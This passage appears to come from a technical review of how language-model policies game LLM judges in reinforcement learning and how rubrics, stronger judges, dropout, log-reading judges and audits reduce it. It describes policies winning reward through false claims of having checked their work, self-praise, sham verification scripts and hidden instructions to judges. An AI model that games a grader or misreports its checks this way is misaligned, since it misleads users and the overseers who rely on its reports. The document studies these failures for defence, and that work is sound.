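In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write mathematical proofs for textbook exercises while looking things up in the book. The prompt for the judge, GLM-5.2, has explicit rules on assertions, citations and instructions hidden in a response. The judge receives the exercise, a correct reference solution and the policy's final proof, divided into numbered steps. It doesn't see the policy's thinking or its exchanges with the textbook, so nothing written there can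 influence the grade.

The prompt tells the judge to accept a statement only if the proof justifies it. When a proof cites a result, it must state the result's conditions, show that they hold, and explain how the result leads to the conclusion, in enough detail for the judge to check the step. A vague appeal to a research paper or to what "is known" is not enough. The judge must also treat everything in the proof as material to evaluate and ignore requests to relax the standard or overlook missing steps.

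Eight separate reviews must all find the proof free of errors. If each review wrongly accepted a faulty proof half the time, independently of the others, all eight would accept it in only 0.4% of cases. But the reviews come from one model with one prompt, so a claim that gets a faulty proof past one review will probably get it past the others. At an acceptance rate of 90% per review, even independent reviews would all pass a faulty proof 43% of the time. The rule would also reject about a third of correct proofs if each review wrongly rejected them 5% of the time.

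After training, the policy's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 79.5%. The same judge model graded the test proofs, so some of the gain could come from persuading the judge. The policy also improved by 1.7 and 2.3 points on two other benchmarks with different judges, which suggests that at least part of the gain is real. Kong and colleagues didn't compare prompts with and without the rules, so the rules' effect is unknown.

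Similar instructions have failed elsewhere. For example, the reference judge that gave a refusal 9 out of 9 also had a rule against responses crafted to win a high score. Unlike that judge or a judge of business plans, the proof judge has the advantage of a reference solution and a task in which it can check every step.

### What a stronger judge fixes

A more capable judge is the simplest remedy, because it needs no new prompt or rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, it identified the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, weighted by importance, that all three reference judges rejected. In a separate comparison, judges that saw no rubric rated overall quality from 1 to 7.

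| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference judges, medical questions | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the reference judges, science questions | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the reference judges rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| New credits that the reference judges rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |
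| Change in overall quality after training, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality after training, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, but they were of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions. Claims that rely on these mistakes should therefore succeed less often with a strong judge, but still sometimes succeed.

The last two rows of the table point to a problem that the judge can't solve. In the medical run with the strong judge, reference judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers were more complete, by about one point out of seven, but less accurate and much less concise.

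The rubrics help explain this. Criteria that test whether something is present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that test whether a statement is true or that forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the second group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This imbalance matters for self-advocacy because a lenient judge may give credit for a topic that a response only claims to cover. A response that says it covers measurement and reporting, for example, at least mentions both topics. Only a criterion about truth or unsupported statements would deduct points if the claim is false. The study didn't count claims separately, so it can't show how much of the mistaken credit came from them.

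Strong judges also cost more. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini per input token and 25 times as much per output token. They could afford to use it for periodic tests but not for every response in training.

### Changing how the rubric pays

Yang, Guo and colleagues kept the cheap judge but left out a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The judge scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is left out.

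Leaving out about half the criteria during training (dropout) raised the late-training scores that a stronger judge gave an 8-billion-parameter policy. It scored 30.1% on medical questions, compared with 28.2% without dropout, and 57.4% on science questions, compared with 50.4%. On the science questions, the share of criteria that the training judge credited and the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. The full-rubric score in training hardly changed. The stronger judge's science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without dropout, so dropout only slowed the decline. Leaving out 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical result than leaving out none.

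Dropout may do little against broad claims. On average, it only scales down what a claim earns, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling. What remains is noise, which the paper suggests slows the learning of a shortcut. If a claim wins n criteria of equal weight and training leaves out a share f of the rubric, the paper's formulas give a noise relative to the average gain of

$$\sqrt{\frac{f}{(1-f)\,n}}$$

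At f = 0.5, the noise is as large as the gain for a claim that earns credit on one criterion, but only a quarter as large as the gain for a claim that earns credit on 16. A statement like "the response meets the rubric criteria" doesn't depend on any particular criterion, so it could keep earning credit whichever criteria are missing.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how criteria combine into a score. With an ordinary weighted sum, a medical response can miss the decisive advice and make up the points with easy extras. The paper instead groups the criteria into two to five parts, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding on further tests. A part counts only if the response meets all its criteria and doesn't trigger a "failure clause", such as one against delaying urgent care.

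The table compares two scores. Coverage is the score on each case's own criteria, and appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria that weren't used in training.

| Medical policy, 4 billion parameters | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with grouped criteria and failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

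Grouping recovered some of the lost appropriateness, but the policy remained far below its starting point.

Grouping criteria can lower or raise the reward for a false claim, compared with a weighted sum. Suppose a response meets one of four equally weighted criteria only by claiming to. If each of the other three is met half the time, independently, the claim adds half as much reward on average as it would in a weighted sum. If each is met nine times in ten, the claim adds almost three times as much, because it often completes the group. Grouping would therefore discourage empty responses that boast, but it could make a single false claim more valuable to a policy that is otherwise good.

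The paper also tested its rewards before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points and the grouped reward by 2.2. Deleting the key advice lowered the weighted-sum reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Developers could add an unsupported claim of verification to these edits and measure how much it changes the reward before they start training.

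Another approach is to find and fix a rubric's gaps before grading with it. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a response that gets full marks despite a serious defect, and another repairs the rubric to catch it. For example, a response that placed Paris in Asia got full marks under a rubric that required only the capital of France. After up to seven rounds, grading with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go.

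The repaired criteria must contain the facts that the judge needs. This should make claims less effective, because "gives the pH of pure water at 50 °C as about 6.63" is harder to satisfy with a boast than "discusses the effect of temperature thoroughly". However, none of these three methods targets self-advocacy, and the results above don't measure it.

### Running the check or reading the log

A program or judge can detect a false claim about a check by repeating the check or reading the log of what the policy did, but it can't test self-praise this way.

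The judge has to base its verdict on the log, since *Gaming the Judge* showed that having the log isn't enough. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) includes a prompt for this purpose. The judge reads an agent's record and decides whether one criterion was satisfied, violated or not applicable, and it must not guess whether the task succeeded. For a violation, it must give the step number and quote the action word for word.

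That prompt requires a quotation only for a violation, so a judge that wrongly accepts a claimed check can mark the criterion as satisfied with one sentence of explanation. Before crediting a claim of verification, the judge should have to quote the step where the test ran and the output it produced. If it can't find such a step, the claim should get no credit.

Kong and colleagues used a frozen copy of the untrained policy as a judge that read logs during training. The judge examined each use of the textbook, including the request, what came back and how the policy reasoned next. It labelled each use useful, neutral or harmful, and training gave less credit to harmful ones. The judge wasn't used to detect false claims, but the study shows that a log-reading judge can work inside a training loop without being stronger than the policy.

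Such a judge takes a lot of compute, because logs are long and it must give a verdict on every action. Kong and colleagues allowed up to 65,536 output tokens per verdict. A log can also contain a sham check, such as a script that only prints an invented number. The audit by Sediqin and colleagues does not catch such checks.

### An audit that separates claims from strictness

Before choosing a defence, a developer needs to know how much the claims raise a response's score. Grading the same responses with and without the claims, using the same judge prompt, measures this separately from the effect of a stricter judge.

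The numbers in this example are invented. A developer takes 200 responses that contain self-advocacy and 200 that don't, all from the same policy and the same kind of prompt. The audit then has four steps:

1. The judge grades the 200 responses with claims as written, using the ordinary training prompt.
2. Another model deletes only the claims, and the judge grades the responses again with the same prompt.
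3. The judge grades both versions with a strict prompt that gives no credit for claims and requires quotations.
4. It grades the 200 responses that never contained claims with both prompts.

| Responses | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With claims, as written | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| The same responses, claims deleted | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| Other responses, never had claims | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

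Under the ordinary prompt, the claims add 0.80 − 0.68 = 0.12 to the score. A developer who only regraded the original responses under the strict prompt would see a fall of 0.24 and might attribute all of it to the claims. About half comes from strictness, since responses without claims lose almost as much as the edited ones do. Under the strict prompt, the claims add only 0.01, so that prompt stops rewarding them, but it also lowers the scores of honest responses.

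If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.3, the estimate of 0.12 would have a margin of error of about 0.04, so the 0.01 could easily be chance. Grading a subset twice without editing it in between would show how much the judge's grades vary.

When deleting a claim, the editor must keep any answer that comes with it. For example, "I recalculated the pH at 50 °C and got 6.63" contains both a claim of checking and an answer, 6.63. A person should check a sample of the edits for lost content. Because deletion shortens the response, the judge should also grade a version with neutral filler in place of each claim.

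The same editor could work during training, deleting claims from every response before the judge grades it. The deleted claims would then not affect the score. This would add a model call for each response, and the policy could still learn to phrase claims in ways that the editor misses.

### Penalising false checks without punishing true ones

A rule that deducts marks for every report of checking penalizes many true reports. A reader who asks for a dose calculation benefits from knowing that the model did it twice, and a programmer needs to know which tests ran. The rule also teaches the model to stop mentioning its checks without giving it any more reason to do them, so readers can no longer tell a checked answer from an unchecked one.

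The table shows how different rules treat the same behaviour, assuming that the judge applies them without mistakes.

| Rule | Check shown in the response | True report, check not shown | False report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit every report | Gains | Gains | Gains |
| Penalise every report | Loses | Loses | Loses |
| Credit only checks in the response | Gains | No effect | No effect |
| Credit or penalise according to the log | Gains | Gains | Loses |

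Without a log, the third rule is the safest choice. It encourages a policy to show the checks it has done, and it doesn't penalize honest statements that the judge can't confirm.

Rewarding checks can also produce too many of them. Kong and colleagues saw something similar with textbook lookups. When they rewarded only correct proofs, the policy consulted the textbook in 6.7% of attempts. They then added a bonus for correct proofs that included at least one successful lookup, and the share rose to 79.9%, with an average of 5.9 lookups per attempt. When the log-reading judge also reduced the credit for useless lookups, the average fell to 3.0 and accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.5%.

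A reward for verification needs similar conditions. A calculation that derives 6.63 from the ion product of water should earn credit once, if the figure matters to the answer and the steps are right, and repeating it under a heading such as "Verification" should earn no additional credit.
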